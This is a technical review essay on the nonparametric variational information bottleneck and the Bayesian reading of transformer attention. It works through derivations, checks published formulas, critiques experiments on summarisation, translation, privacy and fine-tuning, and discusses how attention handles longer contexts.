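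| Quantity | Component 1 | Component 2 | Prior component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | $(2,0,0,0)$ | $(0,1,0,0)$ | $(0,0,0,0)$ |
| Variance | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight in the mixture | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Posterior probability | 0.382 | 0.514 | 0.104 |
| Estimate | $(1.5,0.5,0,0)$ | $(0.2,1,0,0)$ | $(0.333,0.333,0,0)$ |

The output is $(0.710, 0.740, 0, 0)$. Impulses at the same three centres, with the same mixture weights, would give $(1.106, 0.355, 0, 0)$, which is farther from the query.

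Width also lowers a component's probability when the query is close to its centre, because a wide Gaussian spreads its probability over a larger region. This effect grows with the number of coordinates. With 256 coordinates and a key dimension of 256, the noise variance is 16. Suppose two equally weighted components share a centre, one with variance 1 and the other with variance close to zero. For a query exactly at that centre, the narrow component is about 2,300 times as probable as the wide one, while the wide component's estimate gives the query a weight of only 1/17. In a model of that size, uncertainty can therefore affect which component attention selects far more than how much of the query it keeps.

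Evaluation also differs from training in a way that averaging does not remove. Suppose the mixture has only one component, with mean 0 and variance 2, and the noise variance is 2. Training draws one vector from it, so attention returns that vector whatever the query is, and the output averages 0. Evaluation returns half the query. Drawing many vectors from the component would remove this difference, because attention would then give more weight to the samples near the query. Henderson and Fehr leave that option to future work.

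### Checking the published bias term

To run evaluation as a softmax, an implementation needs the logarithm of the Gaussian density. Fehr and Henderson write part of it as a bias for each component, but their 2023 preprint gives two versions. The main text contains $-\frac{1}{2}\|\mu_i/r_i\|^2$, while the appendix has $-\frac{1}{2}\|\mu_i/r_i^2\|^2$. Expanding the square in the density shows which is right:

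$$\log g(u; \mu_i, r_i^2) = \sum_k \left(\frac{u_k\, \mu_{ik}}{r_{ik}^2} - \frac{\mu_{ik}^2}{2 r_{ik}^2} - \frac{u_k^2}{2 r_{ik}^2} - \log r_{ik}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The squared centre has $r_{ik}^2$ below it, as in the main text. The appendix version would divide by $r_{ik}^4$.

Both versions omit the third term, $-u_k^2 / 2r_{ik}^2$. This term cancels in the softmax only if it is the same for every component, which requires all components to have equal variances. The prior component usually has a different variance from the others. Henderson and Fehr's original formula uses the full density and is correct.

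For the query in the table, the omission has little effect. The main-text formula gives posterior probabilities of 0.350, 0.547 and 0.104, and the appendix version gives 0.414, 0.502 and 0.084. But the missing term grows with the square of the query's length. For the query $(10,10,0,0)$, component 1 should get almost all the weight, because it is the widest and a query so far from every centre is most likely under it. The main-text formula gives it only 0.61. The missing term therefore directs unusual queries to wide components. Without it, the prior component gets too little weight for long queries whenever it is wider than the others, which weakens its role as a fallback for the unknown.

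### What ordinary regularisation could supply

Several parts of NVIB work with ordinary attention and need no Bayesian account of it. Any network can add Gaussian noise to its context vectors and train with a penalty on how much information they carry, as single-vector variational autoencoders did long before NVIB. A network can also learn a number for each vector, add it to the attention score, and penalise it so that some vectors drop out.

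The reading provides the rules that connect these parts. Because it treats the added number as a log prior weight, the norm term is subtracted so that a vector's noise does not change its prior weight. The reading also determines how variance should affect both the selection of a component and the estimate, and it provides attention over the average code. The Dirichlet process lets one penalty cover the whole set, so the network can reduce the information it carries by using fewer vectors or vaguer ones.

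The early studies compared whole models with and without NVIB, or with simpler kinds of noise, so a better result for NVIB does not show that query denoising caused it. An experiment could isolate the effect of denoising by training with NVIB and then replacing the evaluation formula with biased attention over the centres alone.

### An autoencoder for sentences

Henderson and Fehr presented the first experiments, from 2022, as a proof of concept. They trained small autoencoders on 405,000 sentences of 5 to 20 tokens from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The encoder and decoder each had one layer, one attention head and 256-dimensional vectors. Every model started from random weights, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

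The main comparison models used the same Gaussian noise without the Dirichlet process. One kept all the vectors, another pooled them into a single vector, and a third kept vectors at fixed, evenly spaced positions. BLEU measures the overlap between the reconstruction and the original, with 100 for a perfect match. To judge generation, Henderson and Fehr used reverse perplexity, which is the perplexity on real sentences of a language model trained on generated ones. Lower is better, and a generator that produces little variety scores worse.

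| Model | Share of vectors kept | BLEU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors, Gaussian noise | 1 | 99.55 | 1.29 |
| One vector, max pooling | one vector | 66.17 | 1.10 |
| Every fourth vector | 0.25 | 95.32 | 1.62 |
| NVIB, weak penalty on vectors | 0.79 | 99.46 | 2.87 |
| NVIB, medium penalty | 0.47 | 92.26 | 5.06 |
| NVIB, strong penalty | 0.17 | 31.94 | 1.29 |

NVIB learned to vary the number of vectors as well as their content. But a fixed rule of keeping every fourth vector gave better reconstruction and generation than NVIB did with nearly half of them. Henderson and Fehr acknowledge that the fixed rule balanced the two goals better on average, and they suspect that NVIB is harder to optimise. Individual NVIB runs did well on both, including one that kept just over half the vectors. On sentences of 21 to 50 tokens, longer than any in training, this model again kept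 about half, almost exactly as many as a rule of keeping every second vector.

The perplexities and the companion measure of fluency are useful at most for ranking the models, because their absolute values are hard to believe. A perplexity of 1 means that a language model predicts every token with certainty, which no model can do for unseen Wikipedia sentences. The NVIB autoencoder scored 1.00 on the fluency measure, yet one of its samples begins "the game, might orchestralnta and had from the game of conservation".

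### From characters towards words

Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023) then applied NVIB inside the encoder in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*. They trained a six-layer encoder on individual characters from the smaller Wikitext-2 collection, and the network had to restore text with a tenth of its characters deleted at random. The first three layers used ordinary attention, and the last three used NVIB with penalties that grew stronger towards the top. A connection between NVIB layers passed each vector's pseudo-count upwards, which helped the layers give weight to the same vectors.

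The lower layers kept about 99 per cent of the vectors, and the last layer kept about 35 per cent. The remaining vectors often corresponded to words, although the training data did not mark words as units. To measure this, Behjati and colleagues split the text wherever the most attended vector changed, and matched the resulting segments to words. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.9 per cent for NVIB and 64.5 per cent for a standard transformer. The standard transformer had higher precision (95.5 against 85.2 per cent) because most of its segments were one or two characters inside a word, but its recall was lower (56.5 against 79.0 per cent).

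NVIB's representations also carried more linguistic information than the standard model's. A small classifier trained on the frozen final layer sorted scientific papers into subfields with an average F1 of 48.0 per cent for NVIB and 45.1 for the standard model. In a test of detecting swapped neighbouring words in a sentence, accuracy was 60.8 per cent for NVIB and 54.7 for the standard model, where guessing gives 50. NVIB also reconstructed text better from input with swapped, inserted, deleted or substituted characters, and its advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

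A difference in training length weakens the comparison. Behjati and colleagues matched the two models on reconstruction loss, which took 2,500 training steps for the standard transformer and 8,000 for NVIB. The NVIB model was already ahead in the first layer, where both models use ordinary attention. From that layer, a classifier could identify the tense of a sentence's main verb with 83.4 per cent accuracy for NVIB and 73.1 per cent for the standard transformer. Longer training may explain part of that difference, though the NVIB layers above could also have influenced the first layer during training.

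The loss in the paper's appendix also contains an error. It sets $\kappa$, the number of sampled vectors, to 1, which makes every term of $L_D$ cancel and the penalty on pseudo-counts always zero. Elsewhere the paper describes drawing one vector from each component, so $\kappa$ grows with the length of the text and the penalty is nonzero. The error is probably in the printed formula rather than in the training.

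### Private text embeddings

A more recent application keeps the noise after training, with the aim of letting people share vector representations of texts without revealing the texts themselves. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) puts an NVIB layer on top of BERT, a pretrained encoder, and trains it on the task that others will use the data for. The system then shares one random sample of weights and vectors. It has no residual connection around the attention step, because that connection would let the original vectors bypass the noise.

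They measure privacy by the Rényi divergence between the sampling distributions for two texts $x$ and $x'$:

$$D_\lambda(Q \,\|\, Q') = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1} \log \int Q(S) \left(\frac{Q(S)}{Q'(S)}\right)^{\lambda - 1} dS$$

A low value means that someone who sees the sample $S$ can hardly tell which text it came from. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the value approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in NVIB's loss. That loss measures each text's divergence from the prior rather than from other texts, but drawing all texts towards the same prior also makes them harder to tell apart. The experiments used $\lambda = 1.1$.

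One baseline in this study bears on the role of the Dirichlet process. It adds learned Gaussian noise to each token's vector independently, without random weights or a joint penalty on the set. The table gives accuracy, or correlation for the similarity task, and the largest divergence between any two test texts:

| Task | Score, NVIB | Score, independent noise | Largest divergence, NVIB | Largest divergence, independent noise |
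|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 83.0 | 81.1 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 85.2 | 83.6 | 1.41 | 6.61 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 64.8 | 64.1 | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 89.5 | 87.1 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.7 | 92.3 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

NVIB has the lower divergence on every task shown and the better score on all but sentiment. On the entailment task, however, adding fixed-size noise to a single pooled vector gave an accuracy of 66.9 per cent, higher than NVIB's, with a larger divergence of 2.71. The scores come from the best of five runs, chosen on validation data, so small differences mean little.

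El Zein and Henderson also convert the divergences into a formal guarantee. For a given text, the probability of any set of outputs is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times its average over other texts, plus a small allowance for failure. On the paraphrase task $\epsilon$ is 10.70, which permits a factor of about 44,000, so the guarantee is loose even though the measured divergences are small.

These results support treating the vectors and their weights as one random object rather than adding noise to each vector separately. They do not test the evaluation formula, because the system also samples at test time and attention only reads from impulses.

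In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) insert NVIB before the output layer of a frozen language model to make the model less likely to reproduce books it has memorised. They use a different control, an ordinary transformer layer trained in the same place. With Llama-3.1-8B, the number of extractable passages from *Animal Farm* fell from 1,506 to 502 with the ordinary layer and to 106 with NVIB. The ordinary layer, which has no bottleneck, therefore achieved about 72 per cent of NVIB's reduction. For *Crime and Punishment*, the counts were 1,432, 1,219 and 957, so the ordinary layer achieved 45 per cent of the reduction.

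## Testing the reading on pretrained models

The networks in the experiments so far were trained with NVIB, so the results could not show how ordinary transformers represent information. Fehr and Henderson therefore tested models pretrained without it. They converted each model into an NVIB model with the same outputs, increased its uncertainty without further training, and measured the effect on its summaries and translations. The first version of the study, from December 2023, reported results on summarisation, and the version for the COLM conference in 2024 added translation.

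### Converting a pretrained model

The conversion puts an NVIB layer in front of every attention operation. As before, the layer gives each context vector $z_i$ a centre, a variance and a pseudo-count, but fixed formulas supply these numbers instead of training:

$$\mu_i = z_i, \qquad \sigma_i = b\,\bar\sigma, \qquad \log c_i = \frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}} + a\,\omega$$

The centre is the context vector. The pseudo-count grows with the vector's length exactly as the prior weight does in the original construction, so the length terms cancel and ordinary attention scores remain. Fehr and Henderson call this the identity initialisation. The numbers $a$ and $b$ control the uncertainty. Raising $b$ widens every component, and lowering $a$ gives the context vectors less weight relative to the prior component.

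Fehr and Henderson computed the remaining quantities from the model's own vectors. They ran the model on the texts used to fine-tune it and recorded the context vectors at every layer. The mean $\bar z$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$ of these vectors define the prior component, which replaces the standard Gaussian of earlier NVIB models. The prior component's log pseudo-count is the average of $\|z\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d}$, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the same quantity. With $b = 1$, each context vector is as uncertain as the prior.

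About 200 documents are enough to estimate this empirical prior. In the encoder of BART, the summarisation model in the study, the mean was close to zero and the variance was about 0.1 for both news articles and chat dialogues. The prior therefore seems to describe the model's vectors in general more than the subject matter of its training texts.

Encoder self-attention, cross-attention and decoder self-attention each have their own $a$ and $b$, so there are six numbers to choose.

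### From identical outputs to different ones

Fehr and Henderson used two versions of BART-large, one trained to summarise news from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. With $a = 10$ and $b$ at about $10^{-38}$, the converted models produced the same summaries as the originals. This checks the implementation, but the algebra guarantees the result for any transformer.

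Fehr and Henderson then gradually moved the settings from this point towards extreme uncertainty. The summaries began to differ from the original ones, but their scores on the original type of text stayed about the same over a considerable range of settings. They conclude that adding uncertainty produces a family of different but equally good models.

This result is more informative, because a network won't necessarily tolerate such changes. For example, reducing the precision of the XSum model's weights to 4 bits lowered its validation score from 36.47 to 35.05. But a document has many acceptable summaries, and other small disturbances might also replace one acceptable summary with another. Testing whether this kind of uncertainty is special would require comparing it with other disturbances that change the summaries by the same amount.

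### Summaries and translations in new domains

The main test measured how well each model summarised kinds of text it had not learned to summarise. The scores are Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Test data | XSum model, original | XSum model, NVIB | CNN/DailyMail model, original | CNN/DailyMail model, NVIB |
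|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 16.61 | 19.42 | 29.99 | 29.33 |
| XSum | 36.42 | 36.25 | 13.12 | 13.99 |
| Curation Corpus (news) | 14.37 | 17.61 | 24.99 | 25.04 |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 18.33 | 21.94 | 22.42 | 22.60 |
| WikiHow (instructions) | 13.43 | 15.25 | 9.26 | 9.41 |

The XSum model improved by 1.8 to 3.6 points on every new kind of text and lost 0.17 on its own kind of text. The CNN/DailyMail model gained less than one point on every new kind and lost 0.66 on its own. For comparison, storing the weights with 8 bits never raised a score by more than 0.10.

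For each model and dataset, Fehr and Henderson tried 50 random combinations of the six settings and kept the one that did best on that dataset's validation set, so some of the validation gain could be luck. The test scores suggest that this matters mainly for the CNN/DailyMail model. Its gain on SAMSum fell from 0.46 in validation to 0.18 in testing, and its gain of 0.24 on CNN/DailyMail became a loss of 0.66. The XSum model's gain on CNN/DailyMail hardly changed, from 2.86 to 2.81, and its gain on SAMSum fell from 4.61 to a still substantial 3.61.

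The translation experiments used Marian, a smaller encoder-decoder model trained on the OPUS100 collection, with 100 random combinations for each dataset. The scores are BLEU:

| Test data | English–German, original | English–German, NVIB | English–French, original | English–French, NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS100 | 24.78 | 24.84 | 35.22 | 35.22 |
| Bible | 23.02 | 22.95 | 27.23 | 27.41 |
| IWSLT (talks) | 27.16 | 27.30 | 39.03 | 39.28 |
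| TedTalks | 24.80 | 25.06 | 31.92 | 32.43 |

Five of the six scores on new kinds of text went up, but the largest gain was 0.51, on a test set of about 1,000 sentences. Fehr and Henderson suggest that translation benefits less because it has to preserve information, whereas summarisation has to discard it. The results fit that explanation, but without confidence intervals it is hard to say how many of these gains are real.

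### How much of the gain comes from length

The added uncertainty also changed the length of the summaries. The XSum model had learned to write about 20 words whatever the document, but now it wrote more on datasets with long reference summaries and less on datasets with short ones. Fehr and Henderson treat length as a sign of how much information a document contains, so they count this adaptation as part of the improvement. But a length closer to the reference's also raises the Rouge-L score directly.

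The averages they report allow a rough estimate of this effect. If Rouge-L is the usual F-score $R$, a summary of $m$ words and a reference of $r$ words with $L$ matching words in order have $R = 2L/(m + r)$, so $L = R(m + r)/2$. Treating every summary of the XSum model as having the average length gives these validation figures:

| Test data | Reference length | Summary length, before and after | Matching words, before and after |
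|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.9 | 20.7, 30.8 | 6.5, 8.6 |
| Curation Corpus | 85.2 | 19.3, 28.2 | 7.5, 10.0 |
| SAMSum | 20.3 | 17.4, 16.6 | 3.5, 4.3 |
| WikiHow | 6.5 | 16.4, 14.4 | 1.5, 1.6 |

On WikiHow, the summaries became two words shorter while the number of words matching the reference barely changed, so the shorter length alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain. On CNN/DailyMail, the summaries grew by half and covered more of the reference, but the share of their words that matched it fell from 31 to 28 per cent. Making the original model write longer summaries might have had a similar effect.

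The SAMSum results are the best evidence that the content of the summaries changed. The summaries' average length moved slightly away from that of the references, yet the number of matching words rose by about a fifth. Fehr and Henderson also found that the lengths of individual summaries followed those of their references more closely, which can't be seen from the average.

Length may also explain why the CNN/DailyMail model gained so little. Fehr and Henderson's decoding settings forced it to write at least 56 tokens, so it could not match the length of 20-word references. The XSum model could write anything from 11 to 62 tokens. Fehr and Henderson instead speculate that the CNN/DailyMail model mostly learned to select sentences, while XSum required more generalisation.

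A direct control would tune the original models' length limits and the decoder's bias toward longer outputs, using the same 50 trials on the same validation data. If NVIB still did better when both models' summaries were equally long, length could not explain the improvement.

### What the added uncertainty does inside attention

Fehr and Henderson also found that, at the best settings, attention generally moved away from punctuation and other special tokens and towards the prior component.

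Suppose first that $b$ is close to zero. Before normalisation, each context vector then has the weight $\exp(u \cdot z_i/\sqrt{d} + a\omega)$. The prior component's log pseudo-count is the average of $\|z\|^2/2\sqrt{d}$, which equals

$$\frac{\|\bar z\|^2 + p\,\bar\sigma^2}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

The evaluation formula then subtracts one term for the length of $\bar z$ and another for the component's width. When $\bar\sigma^2$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$, these terms almost exactly cancel the pseudo-count, leaving a weight of about $\exp(u \cdot \bar z/\sqrt{d})$. In BART's encoder, $\bar\sigma^2$ is about 0.1 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 8, so the pseudo-count and the width term differ by only about 0.04 in the exponent.

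The prior component therefore acts almost like one more ordinary context vector, placed at the average embedding. The output is approximately

$$g\,\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z) + (1 - g)\,\bar z, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i \exp(u \cdot z_i/\sqrt{d} + a\omega)}{\sum_i \exp(u \cdot z_i/\sqrt{d} + a\omega) + \exp(u \cdot \bar z/\sqrt{d})}$$

This closely resembles the learned attention sink described earlier, with $\bar z$ in place of the origin. Lowering $a$ has the same effect as raising the sink's score.

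The width setting $b$ has a similar effect. At 0.5, the largest value searched for BART, a context vector in the encoder has a variance of 0.025. The query then makes up only 0.3 per cent of the component's estimate, which matters little unless the projected query is a very long vector. But the width penalty adds up over 1,024 coordinates and makes every context vector about five times less likely relative to the prior component.

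These calculations use the average variance in the encoder and the published bias term. Both that term and the published pseudocode omit the effect of the query's length. If the code matches the pseudocode, the experiments tested an approximation to denoising attention rather than the exact posterior mean.

### Are pretrained transformers implicitly Bayesian?

The first version of the study concluded that the results support the hypothesis that pretrained transformers "are implicitly NV Bayesian models". NV stands for nonparametric variational, and Fehr and Henderson use the term for models of the NVIB kind. The COLM version draws a milder conclusion, that NV Bayesian models accurately characterise how transformer embeddings represent information.

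In the converted model, a large variance marks differences between vectors as unreliable, and denoising attention ignores those differences. If the summaries remain good on familiar text and improve on new text, the discarded information must have been unreliable. The model was not retrained, so Fehr and Henderson infer that it had already learned which information was reliable, and that NVIB exposes this knowledge.

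The conversion would succeed for any network, so it cannot support the inference on its own. The experiments with added uncertainty could support it, but the identity initialisation gives every context vector in a layer the same variance, so the variance cannot be used to identify an unreliable vector. The pseudo-counts differ between vectors only by the length term that restores ordinary attention. Fehr and Henderson also suggest that a vector's squared length reflects the importance of its information. The results are weak evidence for this, because the conversion needs the length term whether or not the suggestion is true.

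In the approximate formula, the ordinary attention score determines how much information is discarded. When no context vector matches the query well, the output moves towards the average embedding. Fehr and Henderson could reply that a Bayesian estimator should do this, since weak evidence should leave the estimate close to the prior mean. A more modest explanation of the same behaviour is that the models benefit from a better attention sink.

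An experiment could separate these explanations by adding one ordinary token to each attention layer of the original model and tuning its score on the same data. If a token at the average embedding gave the same gains as NVIB, the Gaussian widths and the Dirichlet process would be unnecessary. If a zero vector or a random vector of similar length worked just as well, the estimated prior would be unnecessary too. If the average embedding did clearly better than these vectors, that would support the Bayesian account.

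Fehr and Henderson tune the settings on the new domain, so data from that domain helps decide how much information to discard. This makes the result weaker evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. A stricter test would choose the settings on one new domain and apply them unchanged to another. Fehr and Henderson present the tuning as a strength because it requires no gradients and takes far less compute than fine-tuning, which is a reasonable argument for a practical method.

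The baselines also don't rule out other explanations. Fehr and Henderson chose quantisation because earlier work had found that it can act as a regulariser, and they excluded methods that require training. But quantisation is mainly meant to preserve a model's outputs while using less memory and computation, and the quantised models had no settings tuned to the new domain. Changing the softmax temperature or adding random noise to the embeddings would also require no training, and either could be tuned with the same number of trials as NVIB.

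Even if the results held up against all these controls, they would be indirect evidence, because the experiments measure only outputs. The Bayesian model also predicts how projected queries scatter around the context vectors, but Fehr and Henderson did not test this prediction.

### Fine-tuning with NVIB

Fehr and Henderson expected the converted models to generalise still better after further training with NVIB. Fehr, Baia and colleagues tested this on speech, text, graphs and images in *Fine-tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation* (2025), and Fehr's thesis gives the full results. The models had 5 million to 317 million parameters. The comparison models used either no regularisation or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

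| Task and test data | Measure | No regularisation | Dropout | NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality, Tencent | Correlation | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language identification, FLEURS | F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Language identification, VoxPopuli | F1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Toxic comments, CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 49.1 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Missing links in a graph, FB15k-237 | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
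| Images from few examples, CIFAR-FS | Accuracy (%) | 93.57 | 93.55 | 93.88 |
| Private images, PrivacyAlert | F1 (%) | 78.41 | 76.26 | 79.40 |

The first four rows test models on data that differs from their training data. The speech-quality model, for example, was trained on English recordings and tested on Chinese ones. The graph task includes entities absent from training, while the two image tasks in the table use test data similar to the training data. In a broader image test, NVIB did best on six of nine new datasets.

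NVIB usually matched or slightly beat the alternatives. On VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, it did no better than the unregularised model. On toxic comments it was well behind dropout, although the results varied by about six percentage points between runs. Fehr reports that accuracy on this task improved after masking the tokens that received the least attention. Because masking is an additional intervention, the improvement does not show that NVIB training was enough by itself.

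The comparison with dropout is also uneven, because the researchers tried eight strengths of the NVIB penalty for each task but kept dropout at its usual rate of 0.1.

Fine-tuning required several changes to the method. The prior component started from the original NVIB settings instead of the empirical ones, and in most experiments the network could learn the component's mean. A cap on the total pseudo-count prevented numerical failures. Some deeper models used NVIB only in the earlier layers because the small differences from ordinary attention added up.

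The fine-tuned models do not use the variances during evaluation, which is the change most relevant to the Bayesian reading. Each component becomes an impulse at its centre, and evaluation uses the same formula as training. A component's width therefore no longer affects its probability, and the query no longer enters the average.

Fehr's comparison of this simplified formula with the earlier one is close to the experiment proposed above for isolating the effect of denoising. With a learned prior mean, the simplified version scored 79.40 on private images against 79.09 for the earlier formula, and 0.819 against 0.814 on language identification. Fixing the prior mean at zero made almost no difference. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the earlier formula already beat the unregularised image model's 78.41, so Fehr's claim that the simplification is the main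 source of the gains seems too strong. The results suggest that using the variances at evaluation was unnecessary on these tasks. They are weaker evidence about the exact posterior mean, because the earlier formula omits the query-length term.

The penalty on information also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Language identification worked best with a penalty weight of $10^{-7}$, and increasing it to $10^{-2}$ lowered the validation score on VoxPopuli from 0.86 to 0.71. On private images, a weight of $10^{-7}$ gave 79.24, close to the 79.40 at the chosen weight of $10^{-3}$. On the graph task, reducing the chosen weight a hundredfold left the mean reciprocal rank unchanged.

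For private images and graphs, the thesis reports the same numbers as validation results in one table and as test results in another. One of the labels is probably wrong. If the researchers chose the penalty using test scores, the small gains on these two tasks would be slightly overstated.

Most of the benefit could therefore come from the random noise during training, or from the extra layers, rather than from the information bottleneck. Training the same NVIB layers with the penalty set to zero, and then again with the noise also removed, would help distinguish these possibilities. Comparing NVIB with ordinary Gaussian noise of the same size would test whether the Dirichlet process contributes anything during fine-tuning.

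## Judging what the reading says about generalisation

A transformer may have to generalise to inputs that are longer than those in training or arranged differently. It may also have to solve an unfamiliar task using information in the prompt, or handle text from a new domain, such as chat dialogues when it was trained to summarise news. The reading explains much more about new lengths than about new domains, although Henderson hoped in 2020 that treating representations as distributions would explain how transformers generalise.

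### Longer inputs and different orders

A mixture distribution can have any number of components, and their order doesn't matter, so a context that acts as a mixture of impulses has no fixed length or order. Henderson and Fehr add that attention interpolates between its context vectors, so the range of its outputs does not depend on how many there are. Before the value matrix acts, every output is a weighted average of the context vectors and lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages. Later layers that can handle vectors from this region can also handle the output for a much longer text, as long as its context vectors fall in the same region. If attention summed the vectors instead, a text a hundred times as long could produce an output a hundred times as large.

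These properties come from the weighted average, so the kernel-regression and memory readings explain them equally well. Training still has to keep the context vectors of longer texts in the familiar region. For example, a transformer with learned embeddings for 512 positions has no position embedding for the 513th word.

If a longer context is a larger sample from the same distribution of vectors, the output of attention should settle down as the context grows. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, study how fast this happens when the trained weights stay fixed. For queries within a distance $R$ of the origin, they prove that the error relative to an infinite context falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with $R^2$. For averages over all the outputs of a self-attention layer, they prove a slower rate, $n^{-\beta}$,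 with a constant that grows much less. The exponent depends on what they call the attention horizon:

$$H = \left\|\Sigma^{1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}\right\|_2$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the context vectors and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. $H$ is roughly the largest score that two vectors of typical size can have. For Gaussian vectors the predicted exponent is $\beta = 1/(2(1 + H^2))$, which agrees well with Bohbot and colleagues' simulations. Halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors when $H$ is close to 0, 16 times as many when $H = 1$, and about 1,000 times as many when $H = 2$. A head that selects sharply therefore needs a far longer context before its output stops depending on which vectors the context happens to contain.

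Bohbot and colleagues also tested BigBird, a pretrained model for long texts, on Wikipedia articles in three languages and on news. The error fell more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and more slowly still in layers with a larger horizon. A fine-tuned BigBird sorted scientific papers into 11 categories with 86.4 per cent accuracy. When each query was limited to a random quarter of the keys, accuracy was 84.5 per cent, and doubling that sample added 0.7 points.

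The results support treating a context as a sample from a distribution. But the classification test shortens contexts and doesn't include any longer than those used in training. Also, a stable output is a good estimate only if the implied prior and noise are correct.

### How extra vectors dilute the weights

Often a longer context contains the same relevant passage and many more irrelevant ones. Suppose the score of one relevant vector exceeds the score of every other vector by $\Delta$. Its weight among $n$ vectors is

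$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

With a gap of 5, the weight is 0.60 among 100 vectors, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. For the weight to stay at one half among $n$ vectors, the gap would have to be $\log(n-1)$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 vectors. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention needs the gap to grow logarithmically in general, and that some sparse alternatives, which give low-scoring vectors a weight of exactly zero, do not.

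The Bayesian reading accounts for this dilution. When all vectors have the same length, each has a prior probability of $1/n$. Adding vectors lowers the prior probability of the relevant one but doesn't change the evidence from the query. A denoiser that really faced $n$ equally likely candidates should become less certain in this way.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* measured the effect in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model had learned to find the relevant document among 256 and then had to search up to 10,000. In one layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the size of the output barely changed. The output therefore lost information the model needed even though its size stayed in a familiar range. On one dataset, the model's first answer was right for 95.8 per cent of queries with 500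 documents and for 0.2 per cent with 10,000.

Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents helped. Together with a change that let some layers attend to fewer documents, it raised the 0.2 per cent to 20.0 per cent, close to the 20.2 per cent of a conventional retrieval system built on the same base model. An attention sink that adapted to the length barely helped, which makes sense because a sink leaves the relative weights of the documents unchanged.

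In Bayesian terms, larger scores mean a lower noise variance, but the denoising account gives no reason to lower the variance as the context grows. The change works anyway, which suggests that the original variance was too high for this task, or that finding the right document benefits from a sharper choice than minimising squared error does.

### New tasks in the prompt

Because the prior comes from the context, a model with fixed weights can handle distributions absent from its training data. Smart and colleagues showed this with their shift to new subspaces, and *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* showed it with its construction for new clusters. The latter paper describes the weights as storing what all the tasks have in common and attention as inferring the rest from the prompt.

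The tasks also share a measure of similarity. The query and key matrices determine which differences between vectors affect the scores, and a new task may depend on differences that have no effect. Let the context vectors be $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, equally likely to be the true vector, and let the key be the first coordinate. Both keys are 1, so the head returns $(1, 0)$ for every query, with a squared error of 4. A head that used the second coordinate as its key, observed with noise of variance 1, would have an expected squared error of about 0.27. Repeating both vectors a thousand times in the context would leave the first head's error at 4.

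The single-layer experiments also start from vectors that already describe the task. In a language model, earlier layers have to produce such vectors from the words of the prompt. If they give two different answers almost the same vector, no later head can use its prior to tell them apart. The reading explains how a head can use a new distribution once the context vectors represent it, but not how the network learned to build that representation.

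### New domains

Generalisation to a new domain is harder for the reading to explain because the prompt may contain no examples of the task. For example, a model that has learned to summarise news must apply the same skill to a chat dialogue. The dialogue supplies the impulses, but the skill is in the weights that create the context vectors, form the queries and turn the averages into words.

NVIB provides an indirect argument about generalisation. Its penalty on information should make the network keep only what improves predictions enough to offset the penalty. This may remove details peculiar to the training data and leave more general features. Fehr and Henderson got better summaries in new domains, which fits this argument, but they tuned the uncertainty on those domains and changed the length of the summaries.

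The argument also has a gap, because training data alone determine which information is useful. A bottleneck can remove details that don't help in training, but it can also keep details that help in training and mislead later. Suppose a model sorts pictures into two classes. In training, the background agrees with the class 95 per cent of the time and the object's shape 90 per cent of the time, and either cue takes one bit to store. A penalty that leaves room for only one bit favours the background. If the background becomes uninformative in a new domain, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, although the shape might still have given 90.

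### Why an exact denoiser memorises

Diffusion models pose a more direct challenge to any account of generalisation based on impulses. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a finite set of training images. The exact solution to this training problem is the posterior mean under a prior with an equally weighted impulse at each training image. This posterior mean has the same formula as attention, with training images in place of context vectors.

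*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) explains that a model with this exact denoiser always memorises its training set. Suppose the squared distances from a noisy image to two training images are 1 and 1.5. The nearer image gets 1.28 times the weight of the other when the noise variance is 1, and about 70 billion times the weight when it is 0.01. Because the noise is low in the last steps of generation, those steps move the sample onto a training image. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) therefore compares the procedure to nearest-neighbour retrieval.

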